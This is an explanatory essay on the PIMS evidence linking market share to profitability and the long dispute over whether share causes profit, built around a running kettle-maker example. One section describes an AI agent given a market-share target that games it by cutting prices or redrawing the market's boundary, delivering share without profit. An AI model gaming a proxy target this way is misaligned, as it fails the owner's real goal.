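# Market share and profitability: the PIMS findings, the dispute over cause, and market share as a goal for AI agents

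## What PIMS measured and why the cause matters

Market share is the part of a market's sales that goes to one seller. Businesses with large shares tend to earn more on their capital than businesses with small ones. The best-known evidence for this comes from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database that researchers and large American companies began to build in the early 1970s. Many managers concluded that gaining share would raise profit. Critics answered that a better product, better management or luck can raise share and profit together, in which case a company that gains share by other means, such as cutting prices, may see little benefit. This half-century-old dispute matters to anyone who sets a market-share target for another person or, now, for an AI agent.

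### From General Electric to a shared database

In the 1960s General Electric (GE) made everything from light bulbs to nuclear power stations, and its head office wanted a way to compare such different businesses. Sidney Schoeffler, a GE economist, analysed the units' financial results and strategic characteristics and built a statistical model of what was associated with a high return. Ghemawat (2002), in *Competition and Business Strategy in Historical Perspective*, writes that this "Profitability Optimization Model" appeared to explain a significant fraction of the differences in return among GE's businesses. Management used it to judge the plans and forecasts that divisions submitted. For example, if businesses of a certain kind usually earned 12 per cent, a division of that kind that forecast 20 per cent would have to explain why.

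Robert Buzzell, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, took the method outside GE. He was then running the Marketing Science Institute, a non-profit that connects companies with academic researchers and had recently become affiliated with Harvard. By Buzzell's own account, in INFORMS's memorial profile *Robert (Bob) Buzzell*, the institute started PIMS in 1970, and GE's endorsement helped bring in 57 large American corporations by late 1972. (Farris and Moore, in *The Profit Impact of Marketing Strategy Project*, give 1972 as the starting year.) By the mid-1970s, those companies had supplied data on 620 businesses. A new non-profit, the Strategic Planning Institute, took over the project in 1975, according to USLegal's *Profit Impact of Market Strategies Law and Legal Definition*, and more than 500 companies eventually took part, including some foreign and some small ones.

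These companies supplied the data, helped to pay for the research and received the results, largely as benchmarks. Analysts used regressions to find the weighted combination of market share, product quality, investment, marketing and research spending and several dozen other variables that best matched the businesses' reported returns. The resulting equation gave each business a "par", the return to expect from a business with its characteristics. Such a benchmark is a forecast, and it can work well even when nobody knows why businesses with a given profile earn what they do.

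### The unit and the ratios

GE as a whole has no single market share, because it sells light bulbs and power stations to different customers. PIMS therefore collected its data by business unit, a part of a company that sells a distinct set of products to an identifiable group of customers. GE was reorganising along these lines at the time. In 1968 it had asked the consulting firm McKinsey to review its structure, which then had two hundred profit centres and 145 departments, and McKinsey recommended dividing the company into "natural business units".

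For each unit, managers filled in a long questionnaire on customers, competitors, product quality, costs and capital, with four years of data. The project disguised the dollar amounts to protect the members, so analysts could not learn how big a unit was, and most of the financial measures are useful only as ratios.

For example, a hypothetical kettle maker sells 200,000 kettles a year at $50 each, for revenue of $10 million, in a market where all makers together sell a million kettles for $40 million. Its unit share is 20 per cent (200,000 out of a million). Its revenue share is higher, at 25 per cent ($10 million out of $40 million), because its kettles cost more than average.

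Relative market share compares a seller with its largest rivals. Plain share leaves this comparison out, though a seller with a quarter of the market may be a powerful leader in one industry and a distant second in another. The formula in Marketing Dictionary's *Relative market share* uses only the largest competitor. If that competitor has 40 per cent of revenue, the kettle maker's relative share is 25 divided by 40, or 62.5 per cent. PIMS asked for the shares of the three largest competitors. If the next two hold 15 and 7.5 per cent, the three together have 62.5 per cent, and the kettle maker's relative share against them is 25 divided by 62.5, or 40 per cent.

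Return on investment (ROI) is profit divided by the capital invested. PIMS measured profit before tax and interest, and counted the book value of plant and equipment plus working capital as investment. If the kettle maker earns $1.2 million on an investment of $8 million, its ROI is 15 per cent. ROI also equals profit per dollar of sales (here 12 per cent) times sales per dollar of investment (here 1.25). Farris, Parry and Webster (1989), in *Accounting for the Market Share-ROI Relationship*, used that split on 2,124 PIMS businesses and found that almost all of the variation in ROI associated with share came through profit per dollar of sales. High-share businesses kept more of each dollar of sales as profit, but their sales per dollar of investment were not noticeably higher. This narrows the search for a cause, though Farris, Parry and Webster warned managers against mistaking an accounting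 component for a cause.

A weakness of market share, compared with ROI, is that somebody has to decide where the market ends. InformIT's *Marketing Metrics* reduces the calculation to "us/ (us + them)" and then raises the question of who "they" are. PIMS used the "served market", the segment that a business was seriously trying to sell to, which left a good deal to the judgement of the person filling in the form. If the kettle maker decides that it competes only in premium kettles, a segment worth $20 million, its revenue share doubles to 50 per cent even though nothing else about the business has changed.

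### Why share looked like a good target

Consultants were telling companies to pursue market share before PIMS had published anything. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which Bruce Henderson founded in 1963, had built its business largely on one idea, the experience curve. Aircraft makers had noticed between the wars that labour costs fell by a constant percentage each time the total number of planes they had built doubled. BCG extended the pattern to all of a company's costs, beginning with an analysis for a semiconductor manufacturer in 1966, and estimated that they typically fell 20 to 30 per cent with each doubling, after inflation. At 25 per cent, a component that costs $100 to make will cost $75 once the firm has made twice as many in total, and about $56 after another doubling. The seller with the largest share gains experience fastest, so it should end up with the lowest costs and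 the widest margins. Henderson concluded in a 1973 essay for BCG that "the dominant producer in every business should increase his market share steadily" and that a leader who did not was, on the face of it, failing to compete.

The growth-share matrix turned this reasoning into a tool for dividing up a conglomerate's money. Alan Zakon of BCG first sketched it, according to BCG's *What Is the Growth Share Matrix?*, and Henderson popularized it in a 1970 essay that BCG still quotes: "Margins and cash generated are a function of market share." The matrix sorts a company's businesses by their market share and the growth of their markets. A business with a high share of a slow-growing market is a "cash cow", whose surplus can fund the others. One with a high share of a fast-growing market is a "star". One with a low share of a fast-growing market is a "question mark", which might become a star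 if the company spends enough on it. One with a low share of a slow-growing market is a "dog", and the advice was to sell it. Growth mattered because a company in a growing market can gain share by winning most of the new customers, whereas in a stagnant market it has to take customers from rivals, who will probably fight back. BCG says that about half of the Fortune 500 used the matrix at its height. Ghemawat cites a survey in which 45 per cent of the Fortune 500 industrial companies were using some kind of portfolio planning by 1979.

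The experience curve and the matrix both rest on the assumption that share produces profit. A large data set in which share and profit rose together must have looked like confirmation, and the trade press presented it that way. *Market share, profitability, and business strategy* (1975), a notice in the journal *Planning Review*, first said that most businessmen already believed in a strong link between the two. It then summarised a PIMS paper by Buzzell, Bradley Gale and Ralph Sultan as showing that share is "a major determinant of business profitability".

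Doubts followed within a few years. Critics of the experience curve, among them Ghemawat in an earlier article, pointed out that experience spreads to competitors, that costs fall only if firms work to reduce them, and that several firms chasing the same lead can end up in a stalemate. McLagan (1981), in *Market share*, complained that planners were using simplified versions of these theories and ignoring the more careful ones. Boyd, Haller and Allessio (1982), in *Market‐Share Madness*, wrote that low cost can create the opportunity for a larger share, but that share itself does not assure high profits. This reverses Henderson's order by putting low cost before share. Henderson eventually reversed his position in print, declaring in a 1989 article that "market share is malarkey".

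### Predicting profit and changing it

The word "determinant" can mean that share helps to predict profit, or that a change in share will change profit. The PIMS surveys provide direct evidence only for the first. In the 1975 analysis, a difference of ten percentage points in share went with a difference of about five points in ROI. A banker who knows only that one kettle maker has ten points more share than another could reasonably expect the larger one to have the higher ROI. But this correlation doesn't establish whether the smaller firm would earn five points more if it gained ten points of share.

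Children with bigger feet read better than children with smaller feet, because older children have both bigger feet and more years of schooling. You could make a decent guess at a child's reading level from their shoe size, but giving them larger shoes wouldn't improve their reading. Statisticians call age a common cause here, meaning a factor that raises two things together even if neither affects the other.

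Market share and profit could be correlated for three reasons. Share may raise profit, as in the experience curve, where selling more makes each unit cheaper to produce. Profit may raise share, because a business that earns well can afford more advertising, new factories and a larger sales force, which win customers. Or a third factor may raise both. Bendle and Bagga (2016), in *The Metrics That Marketers Muddle*, give the example of superior products, since people buy more of a better product and will often pay more for it. All three can operate at once, so the dispute is largely about how much of the correlation each explains.

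Henderson's advice depends on the direct effect of share, which is how much profit would change if someone changed share while profit's other causes stayed the same. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the five points of ROI is a direct effect of share and the other four come from better products. The banker's forecast would be just as accurate, but a firm that gained ten points of share with the same product would gain only one point of ROI, less whatever it spent to gain the share.

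PIMS asked its members how the quality of their products compared with that of their competitors' products, so an analyst can compare businesses of similar quality. But no questionnaire can reliably measure luck or management skill. Hildebrandt and Temme (2004), in *The model by Phillips, Chang, and Buzzell revisited*, trace the main criticism of PIMS to a school of management research that regards such unobserved, firm-specific factors as the real drivers of profit.

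A manager can raise share only by changing something else, such as the price, the product or the advertising, and each of these has its own effect on profit. If each kettle costs $35 in labour and materials and the company has fixed costs of $1.8 million a year, it makes the $1.2 million profit above. If it then cuts its price from $50 to $45 and takes 60,000 sales from rivals who do not respond, its unit share rises from 20 to 26 per cent. But the margin on each kettle falls from $15 to $10, so profit falls to $800,000 and ROI from 15 to 10 per cent. Had the company won the same 60,000 customers at the old price with a kettle they liked better, its share would have risen by the same amount, but profit would have risen to $2.1 million, before the cost of designing the kettle.

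### Share as a goal for someone else

A forecaster doesn't change the business, so whatever causes produced the correlation between market share and profitability continue to produce it, but someone who sets a goal interferes with those causes. The person or firm that sets a task is usually called the principal, and the human or AI that carries it out is called the agent. What a principal wants is often hard to measure or slow to arrive. For example, a company's owner may want profit over the next twenty years. The principal therefore picks a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what they want. Market share is a natural candidate, and Bendle and Bagga report that managers commonly defend it as a leading indicator of future success.

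An agent with a market share target will look for the easiest way to hit it. The businesses in the PIMS data with large shares gained them in various ways, many presumably by making something people wanted, and the correlation between share and profitability reflects that history. An agent can raise its share faster by cutting the price, and faster still by redrawing the boundary of the market. The harder it pursues the target, the less the way it gains share resembles how those businesses gained theirs. If share has little direct effect on profit, the owner then gets the share without the profit, a failure that writers on AI safety call causal Goodhart. A human manager who knows what the owner really wants may hold back, but an agent that takes the target literally doesn't have that reason to.

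People also lose sight of the difference. General Motors was the world's largest carmaker before it filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2009. Bendle and Bagga, who use that example, surveyed American managers a few years later and found that more marketing managers prioritised maximising market share than maximising profitability.

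## Surveys of businesses: how strongly share and profit go together

Most of the evidence that large market shares go with high profits is cross-sectional. Researchers compare many businesses over the same few years, but don't follow any one business to see what happens when its share changes. "Market Share: A Key to Profitability", by Buzzell, Gale and Sultan, made the subject famous when it appeared in the *Harvard Business Review* early in 1975. It compared the 620 businesses then in PIMS.

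### Ten points of share, five points of return

Businesses with less than 10 per cent of their market earned an average pretax ROI of about 9 per cent, and those with more than 40 per cent earned about 30 per cent. Across the whole range, ROI was on average five points higher for every ten additional points of share.

Most of the gap lay in profit per dollar of sales. The biggest difference in costs was in purchases from suppliers, which took up about 45 per cent of sales in the businesses with the smallest market shares and about 33 per cent in those with the largest. Purchases can fall as a percentage of sales for several reasons. Suppose the kettle maker buys $20 of parts for each $50 kettle, or 40 per cent of sales. If it grows and gets a bulk discount of $3.50 per kettle, purchases fall to 33 per cent. If it starts making some of the parts itself, purchases also fall, but its manufacturing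 costs rise. If it designs a better kettle that sells for $60 and uses the same $20 of parts, purchases again fall to 33 per cent. Only the bulk discount is clearly a benefit of being large, since the better kettle might have raised both the profit margin and the market share.

Manufacturing costs were about the same fraction of sales at every level of market share, so large businesses were probably not just making more of their own parts. Businesses with the largest shares also rated their products well above their competitors' and charged somewhat more for them, which is consistent with the example of the better kettle.

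Buzzell, Gale and Sultan offered three explanations for the link between share and ROI: economies of scale, market power and the quality of management. In the third, good management causes both high share and high ROI, because a capable team can win customers and control costs. Their article did not establish how much each explanation contributed. De Wit and Steyn (1988), in *The relationship between return on investment and the market share*, concluded that neither this article nor an earlier PIMS article had explained the relationship convincingly.

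The advice to managers was more confident. It was to choose between building share, holding it and "harvesting", which means letting share decline while taking cash out of the business. According to this advice, a business whose share was too small to earn an acceptable return usually had to gain share or leave the market. That choice makes sense only if gaining share would itself raise the return.

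By 1987, when Buzzell and Gale published *The PIMS Principles*, the database held about 3,000 business units. They still reported a strong relationship between share and profit, but they now called the quality of a business's products and services, relative to its competitors', the most important single factor in its long-run performance. One of their supporting figures, given in Process Excellence Network's *Competing Against Price*, is that businesses in the top third for relative quality charged 5 to 6 per cent more, compared with competitors, than those in the bottom third.

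This change mattered a good deal for setting targets, because a manager can pursue quality without pursuing share. But the PIMS evidence on quality was mixed too. An earlier analysis that Buzzell had co-written found that quality did not have a consistently direct effect on ROI. Quality may instead raise profit partly through share, with better products winning customers and the larger volume then lowering costs. In that case, the correlation between share and profit would be partly causal.

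### The same comparison in government data

Companies joined PIMS voluntarily, but in the mid-1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, ordered large manufacturers to report their sales, profits, advertising, research spending and assets separately for each line of business. It aimed to cover the 250 largest industrial companies and the top two firms in every industry, plus others where coverage was thin.

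*Structure-Profit Relationships at the Line of Business and Industry Level* (Ravenscraft, 1982) used the FTC's figures for 1975. Ravenscraft started with 3,589 lines of business and dropped 582 that were missing from the returns for 1974 or 1976, which left 3,007 in 257 manufacturing industries. New and dying businesses tend to have small shares and low profits, so including them could have produced a correlation that reflected the ages of the businesses more than any advantage of size.

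After controlling for sixteen other characteristics, including advertising, research, assets and industry growth, Ravenscraft found that businesses with ten more points of market share earned 1.6 to 1.9 more points of operating income as a percentage of sales. The range reflects different ways of weighting the more erratic businesses. Assets averaged about 65 cents per dollar of sales, so this is very roughly 2.4 to 2.9 points of return on assets, or about half the five-point PIMS figure. The controls probably account for some of the difference, since the PIMS comparison held nothing else constant. Ravenscraft's data also came from a recession year, which may be a poor guide to normal profits.

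The relationship was statistically clear, but it accounted for little of the variation in returns between businesses. In Ravenscraft's sample, the standard deviation, which measures how far businesses typically lie from the average, was about six points for share and 13 points for return on sales. On his lower estimate, six points of share would go with only one point of return on sales. All seventeen characteristics together, including share, explained at most a fifth of the variation in returns.

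The economist Richard Schmalensee also found that market share had extremely weak effects in the FTC data, as Richard Rumelt recalls in *How Much Does Industry Matter?* (1991). Schmalensee reported that the industry a business was in mattered most to its profitability. When Rumelt separated lasting differences from passing ones, he found that most of what mattered was specific to the individual business unit and persisted from year to year. Knowing only a company's market share would therefore improve a banker's profit forecast slightly, but the forecast would still often be badly wrong.

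To find out where the advantage of large businesses came from, Ravenscraft also added terms that let the payoff from advertising, research, assets and plant size vary with a business's share. With these terms included, share had no significant effect of its own. The advantage came mainly from advertising and assets, which earned more for businesses with larger shares. He estimated that extra advertising went with higher profit only in businesses with more than about 4 per cent of their market, and extra assets only in those with more than about 7 per cent.

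This could mean that size makes advertising more profitable, for example because a national brand can spread the cost of a television commercial over more sales. But firms that are unusually good at advertising would tend to grow large, which would produce the same pattern. Ravenscraft acknowledged both possibilities and could not choose between them.

### Share compared with rivals' shares

Economists also doubted that ordinary market share was a good guide to profit, because a firm should earn unusually high profits from its size only if it has an advantage over its rivals. If five equally efficient firms each have 20 per cent of a market, competition should push prices down to their costs, just as it would with twenty firms at 5 per cent each.

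Coate (1983), in *Market Share and Profitability*, therefore used relative share, which is a firm's share divided by the combined share of the four largest sellers. The kettle maker, with 25 per cent of a market where the top four hold 87.5 per cent, has a relative share of 29 per cent. Coate compared 123 large firms, averaging their results over 1976 to 1978. He had profit figures only for whole companies, so he had to average each company's relative share across its businesses.

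A firm with a relative share of 40 per cent had an after-tax profit on sales a little over one percentage point higher than a firm with 20 per cent, other measured factors being equal. The relationship also held when Coate measured profit against assets or equity. Ordinary share predicted profit too, but unlike relative share, it lost statistical significance when he let the effect of advertising vary with share. He took the result as strong support for the view that large firms are more efficient, and as evidence against the view that a few big firms raise profits by tacitly agreeing not to compete.

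One of Coate's checks was for reverse causation. Profitable firms may advertise more and do more research, so he estimated profit, advertising and research jointly, and the estimate for relative share barely changed. But he treated relative share as given, so he did not test whether profitable firms use their money to win share, and his result would look much the same if they did.

### Profitable small businesses and other exceptions

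In 1978 Richard Hamermesh and two colleagues described three companies that earned high returns from small shares: Burroughs in computers, Crown Cork & Seal in cans and Union Camp in forest products. These companies chose the parts of the market where their strengths mattered most and kept their research narrow. They show that a company can earn high returns without a large share, but not how common such companies are, because the three were hand-picked for their success.

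Carolyn Woo and Arnold Cooper then looked for similar cases within PIMS. In a 1982 article they described a group of businesses with low shares and high returns. Many sold standard industrial components or supplies in stable, slow-growing markets. They offered good products at moderate prices. In the growth-share matrix, these businesses would have been "dogs," which companies were advised to sell. Woo and Cooper also studied market leaders with low returns.

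If the relationship between share and profit is not a straight line, an average such as five points of ROI for every ten points of share can mislead. Schwalbach (1991), in *Profitability and market share*, found that a straight line fitted the PIMS data poorly. In services, and in raw and semi-finished materials, businesses with small shares were at least as profitable as those with larger shares. Some businesses in services, retailing and wholesaling were "stuck in the middle", with lower returns than either smaller or larger competitors. ROI fell above a share of 65 to 70 per cent. A small service firm that followed the 1975 advice might therefore have spent money and become less profitable.

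Coate had tested for a curve and found no strong evidence of one. But his figures were averages across each company's businesses, and averaging a 70 per cent share in one market with a 5 per cent share in another hides the very high and very low shares at which Schwalbach saw the line bend.

The relationship also differs between industries. Ravenscraft ran a separate comparison in each of the 241 industries for which he had at least four businesses. Profit rose with share in 169 of them, and the rise was statistically significant in 49. Profit fell significantly in 11. The average industry had only about a dozen businesses, so even a real relationship would often miss statistical significance, and the 169 is probably more informative than the 49. It indicates that profit tends to rise with share in most industries, with many exceptions.

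Fraering and Minor (1994), in *The Industry‐specific Basis of the Market Share‐Profitability Relationship*, tried to verify a 1988 study by William Shanklin. He had found that return on assets rose with market share, although firms could do very well without leading their markets. Their data did not support his findings. They judged the relationship questionable outside certain industries and concluded that pursuing share is not a strategy that most industries can use.

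Studies outside the United States disagree as well, often on small samples. *Advertising, Market Share, And Profitability In The Greek Consumer Industry* (Ventoura–Neokosmidi, 2005) found that share had a positive effect on profitability among 36 Greek makers of consumer goods. De Wit and Steyn found no meaningful relationship among listed South African retailers and furniture companies between 1975 and 1985. They calculated a correlation for each of four groups of companies in each of eleven years, and only three of the 44 were significantly positive.

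The yearly figures differed between groups of companies. In one group of five retailers, market share and ROI were positively correlated in all eleven years, and the correlation was above 0.6 in eight of them. In another group, which included the supermarket chains Pick 'n Pay and OK Bazaars, the correlation was negative every year. Five companies are too few for most of these correlations to be statistically significant, but if the two patterns are real, a pooled average would hide them.

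### Objections to the data

PIMS attracted criticism almost from the start. Anderson and Paine (1978), in *PIMS: A Reexamination*, examined the programme in eight areas and suggested improvements, but still thought it the best attempt so far to collect data on business strategy. Lubatkin and Pitts (1983), in *PIMS: Fact or Folklore?*, accepted that some of the criticisms might be justified but defended the model as valid and valuable. Two years later, they wrote that the dispute was over the Strategic Planning Institute's claim to have discovered universal laws of the marketplace by comparing some 2,000 very different businesses.

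The PIMS sample is too narrow to establish a universal law. Most members were large American corporations interested enough in planning to pay for it. Independent single-product firms and failed companies were rare. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. A conglomerate may keep a small-share business only if it is unusually profitable, which would flatten the slope. Or it may follow the growth-share matrix and withhold money from such a business, which would steepen the slope. The data are also old. *PIMS and COMPUSTAT data* (2009) notes that papers based on PIMS have appeared far less often in the leading journals since about 1990.

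Members also defined their own markets, so the kettle maker could double its reported share by counting only premium kettles. If successful specialists do this more than others, many profitable businesses with small shares will appear in the database with large ones, and the link between share and profit will look stronger than it is.

The FTC avoided this problem by imposing its own industry categories, but many of them were broad, and the average business in Ravenscraft's sample had less than 4 per cent of its market. He also had to take the total size of each market from the census, which counted resold goods, installation work and transfers between factories differently from the FTC. Without corrections, some businesses would have had more than 100 per cent of their market. After correcting the figures, he checked one version of his market shares against outside estimates of how much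 the top four firms sold, and found large discrepancies in only 13 of the 257 industries.

PIMS members also rated the quality of their own products, reporting what percentage of each business's sales came from products superior, equivalent or inferior to those of its leading competitors. The manager of a profitable market leader may well assume that its products are better. If the ratings are inaccurate, comparing businesses with the same rating will remove only part of the effect of quality, and the rest will still appear to be an effect of share.

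Marshall and Buzzell (1990), in *PIMS and the FTC line‐of‐business data*, answered the critics by comparing the two databases. They argued that critics had found different faults in each, so the two would be unlikely to give similar results if either were seriously defective. The results were highly comparable, and Marshall and Buzzell traced the disagreements to particular local causes. Buzzell had helped to found PIMS and was not a neutral judge, but the argument is a good defence of the data's quality. It doesn't help with the dispute over cause, because able managers can raise both share and profit whether their company reports to a research institute or to the government, and both databases would then contain the same misleading correlation.

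Another objection is that some researchers put components of ROI, such as sales per dollar of investment, into their equations alongside possible causes of ROI, such as relative price. *Accounting for the Market Share-ROI Relationship*, by Farris, Parry and Webster, lists this as one of four serious errors. Suppose a larger share raises profit by lowering the cost of parts. An analyst who compares only businesses with the same ratio of purchases to sales has excluded that saving from the comparison, and may wrongly conclude that share has no effect. Another of the four errors is adding components that should be multiplied, which produces an equation that fits some businesses badly.

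They recommended sorting out the accounting before looking for causes. They traced the link between share and ROI to profit per dollar of sales, and found that the largest part of the variation in that figure was associated with the ratio of purchases to sales. This confirmed what Buzzell, Gale and Sultan had seen in a much smaller sample. A company planning to gain share can use the finding to test its plan. If its managers cannot say why a larger share would let them pay less for supplies or charge more for the product, they have little reason to expect the ROI of businesses that already have a larger share.

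### What a comparison of businesses leaves open

A cross-sectional study can correct only for measured differences between businesses. Prescott, Kohli and Venkatraman (1986), in *The market share‐profitability relationship*, did this with path analysis, which divides a correlation into a direct part and a part due to other measured variables. They grouped businesses that faced similar conditions and found both parts in proportions that varied by group, so there may be no single answer to how much of the correlation is causal. But path analysis treats any correlation that the measured variables don't explain as direct, and that part can include the effects of management skill or luck.

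A cross-section also can't show whether high share comes before high profit. Anterasian and Phillips (1988), in *Discontinuities, Value Delivery, and the Share-Return Association*, used several years of data to test whether share in one period predicted profit in a later one. They had annual figures for 1,046 FTC businesses from 1974 to 1977 and ran comparable tests on 396 PIMS businesses. Earlier share never had a significant positive effect on later profit in either set. They argue that share and profit go together because both reflect how well a business serves its customers, and that a change in technology or regulation can disrupt both.

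Four years may be too short for the benefits of a larger share to appear, and failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. Still, the result casts some doubt on the 1975 advice to build or hold share, as does another finding from the FTC data. *Are U.S. Managers Superstitious about Market Share?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that companies that kept their operations stable were more profitable than companies that kept their market shares stable. In a volatile industry, a company that holds a fixed share has to expand and cut back with every swing in demand, which costs money.

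## Theory: why share and profit might move together

Economists and management researchers have proposed several explanations for why businesses with large market shares earn higher returns. The explanations differ most on what happens to returns when a business gains share without improving, for example by cutting its prices.

### How a larger share could raise profit

Henderson's argument about costs combined economies of scale, which depend on how much a firm makes in a year, with learning, which depends on how much it has made in total. The kettle maker's fixed costs of $1.8 million come to $9 per kettle if it makes 200,000 a year, and to about $6.90 if it makes 260,000. It saves about $2.10 per kettle however it won the extra customers, but if it had to cut its price by $5 to win them, it has still lost money on the exchange.

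Gale and Branch (1982), in *Concentration versus Market Share*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that share raises profit through economies of scale. They contrasted this with concentration, the fraction of a market that its few largest sellers hold, which raises profit by helping those sellers to coordinate. They judged scale to be far more powerful. (Gale was also one of the authors of the 1975 PIMS article.)

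Firms can also learn outside the factory. A firm with more customers and larger orders has more chances to find out what works, and its suppliers have more reason to share information with it. Bhattacharya, Morgan and Rego (2022), in *Examining Why and When Market Share Drives Firm Profit*, give the example of Tesla, which used its large sales of electric cars to get better battery designs from suppliers and to improve the software that governs range. They expect learning to matter most in young firms, which know less and have more flexible routines.

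Scale and learning effects both depend on volume, and share is only a rough guide to volume. A firm with 10 per cent of a market of ten million kettles makes five times as many as a firm with 20 per cent of a market of one million. A business can also gain share in a shrinking market while making fewer kettles each year, and then its cost per kettle will rise.

Low costs don't guarantee high profits, because competition may force firms to pass the savings on to customers. Coate concluded that, to earn high profits, large firms must be efficient and also avoid competing away the return on their efficiency. On this view, the benefits of scale are hard to separate from those of market power.

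Market power is a firm's ability to influence the prices it pays and charges. Suppliers may give a large buyer a discount because they depend on its orders. This would fit the PIMS finding that high-share businesses spent a smaller part of their sales revenue on purchases. Retailers may give a leading brand the best shelves because shoppers expect to find it. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite PepsiCo's snacks division, which gets preferential space in many American chains. A discount on parts depends mainly on the size of the order, so a firm that gained its share by cutting prices should get the discount too.

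A firm that buys share with low prices will find it harder to profit by charging customers more, because it has to raise its prices again and some customers will leave when it does. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore expect market power to be worth more where switching is hard. A hospital that has trained its staff on one company's software may put up with a price rise, but someone buying a kettle can choose another brand. Coate was sceptical about this kind of power because a single firm can raise the market price by producing less only if its share is very high, and a firm that escapes competition by making an unusual product may have a small share.

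A high share may also signal quality. People often can't judge a product before they buy it, so they look at what others have bought. Toyota, for example, has advertised itself as "#1 for a Reason". If buyers take popularity as evidence of quality, a popular brand needs less advertising and loses fewer customers. Suppliers and shops may draw the same conclusion and want to be associated with the brand.

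But popularity is good evidence of quality only if better products usually win more customers. The signal therefore depends on quality being a cause of both share and profit. Shoppers who know that a kettle sells well because it is always discounted learn little from its sales about how good it is. If many firms gained share through discounts, shoppers would have less reason to trust bestsellers.

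### Efficient firms that grow

In the 1960s many economists thought profits were high in concentrated industries because a few large firms could easily avoid undercutting one another. Harold Demsetz, an economist at UCLA, came to doubt this after hearing a remark at the University of Chicago's Quadrangle Club. According to Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to economic thinkers, someone there said that General Motors was the only company making money in the car industry. GM was by far the largest American carmaker, but its competitors sold cars in the same concentrated market. Demsetz reasoned that if they were making no money, GM's profits must come from doing something better.

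Demsetz (1973), in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy*, proposed a test to distinguish collusion from efficiency. If the firms in concentrated industries collude, small firms should benefit too, because they sell at the same inflated prices. If the large firms are more efficient, only they should be more profitable in concentrated industries. He found that large firms earned more in concentrated industries than in others, but small firms did not. David Round later found the same pattern in Australia.

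On this account, a kettle maker that finds a cheaper production method can undercut its rivals and still earn more on each kettle. As it grows, its share and ROI rise together. A rival that reaches the same share through discounts alone doesn't have the cheaper method, so it doesn't earn the extra profit.

Demsetz's explanation leaves some room for a direct effect of share. He allowed that a successful firm's advantage might lie in economies of scale, in which case growth would itself reduce costs. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a loop in which an efficient firm sells more, learns from the extra volume and becomes even more efficient. A firm that buys share would also learn from the extra volume, but it would lack the efficiency that the other firm started with.

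More recent evidence supports part of this account. Peltzman (2022), in *Productivity, Prices, and Concentration in Manufacturing*, studied American manufacturing industries over two fifteen-year periods between 1982 and 2012. High and rising concentration went with faster productivity growth, and where profit margins widened, the main reason was higher productivity, not higher prices. This makes collusion a less likely explanation for the margins. But Peltzman compared whole industries, so the study doesn't show whether productivity rose because efficient firms grew or because growth made firms efficient.

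### Lucky firms that grow

In *Causes of Interfirm Profitability Differences* (1974), Richard Mancke showed that share and profit could be correlated even if no firm were better than any other. He built a model in which chance determines profits and tested it with a simple simulation. In the model, firms take risks, such as launching new products, and some are lucky. The lucky firms have more money to invest, so they grow faster, and after some years the largest firms also have the best profit records.

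Suppose four identical firms each start with $1 million of capital and a quarter of the market. Every year each firm launches a product that is equally likely to earn 20 per cent on the firm's capital or nothing. The firms reinvest whatever they earn, and their sales are proportional to their capital. Suppose also that after two years, one firm has had two successes, two have had one each, and one has had none.

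| Successes in two years | Capital | Market share | Average yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.44 million | 30% | 20% |
| One (two firms) | $1.20 million each | 25% each | 10% |
| None | $1.00 million | 21% | 0% |

A researcher who surveyed these firms would find a perfect relationship between share and average return. But each firm's expected return for the following year is 10 per cent, whatever its share. If the smallest firm borrowed enough to become the largest, its expected return on capital would still be 10 per cent.

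People tend to underestimate how long the effects of chance can last. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, which cites Mancke as a forerunner, describes a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down at random each year. Over ten years, it is more likely to stay above its starting point the whole time, or below it the whole time, than to spend five years on each side. A company can therefore stay ahead of an equally good rival for a decade by luck alone.

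The article also describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. If each new customer buys whatever brand a randomly chosen earlier customer bought, the shares of two identical kettle makers will behave in the same way. One of them could end up with 90 per cent of the market because of a few early sales.

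Luck explains returns that stay high less convincingly. In the four-firm example, last year's winner is no more likely than the others to win this year. Rumelt found that much of the variation in returns was specific to the business unit and persisted from year to year, which fresh luck each year would not produce. A single lucky event could produce that persistence if it had lasting consequences, such as a patent on a successful drug, but then something has to keep rivals from catching up.

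### What keeps rivals from catching up

In 1977, Richard Caves, Bradley Gale and Michael Porter published a comment on Mancke's article. Mancke's reply, *Interfirm Profitability Differences* (1977), discusses the statistical evidence and how random-process models relate to an efficient competitive economy. Two years later, Porter asked why unsuccessful firms, which would also like to be profitable, don't copy the efficient firm's methods or the lucky firm's product. This objection applies to both Demsetz and Mancke.

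Porter (1979), in *The Structure within Industries and Companies' Performance*, argued that an industry contains several strategic groups, each made up of firms with similar strategies, and that "mobility barriers" stop firms from moving between them. For example, some food companies advertise their own brands nationally, while others make unbranded products for supermarkets. To join the first group, a company in the second would have to spend heavily on advertising for years, with no certainty of success, so the firms already in the first group can keep earning high returns.

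Porter tested the theory on 38 American consumer goods industries, using average returns on equity from 1963 to 1965. He counted the largest firms, with roughly 30 per cent or more of an industry's sales, as leaders and the rest as followers, leaving out very small firms. If concentration protected every firm in an industry equally, leaders and followers should do well in the same industries, but the correlation between their returns was only 0.14. Advertising and economies of scale were associated with higher returns for leaders but not for followers. Concentration was associated with lower returns for followers, perhaps because powerful leaders were squeezing them.

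Leaders earned 11.7 per cent on average and followers 10.8 per cent, a difference too small to be statistically significant. In 15 of the 38 industries, followers earned at least half a percentage point more than leaders. Followers did well in clothing, footwear and carpets, where size brings few savings or a firm can specialise. Leaders were far ahead in soap, perfume and soft drinks, which firms advertise heavily. Porter asked whether Demsetz would have us believe that the large firms in the industries where followers did well were inefficient.

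Porter's test was crude, as he admitted, because he used a firm's size to guess its strategic group. He and Demsetz also disagreed less than it seems. Demsetz had written that firms can obtain information and resources only at a cost, which is one reason they can't quickly copy a successful rival. Porter accepted that some firms carry out their strategies better than others, and that efficiency and luck might help explain how strategic groups form. He insisted only that neither could explain lasting differences in profit without barriers.

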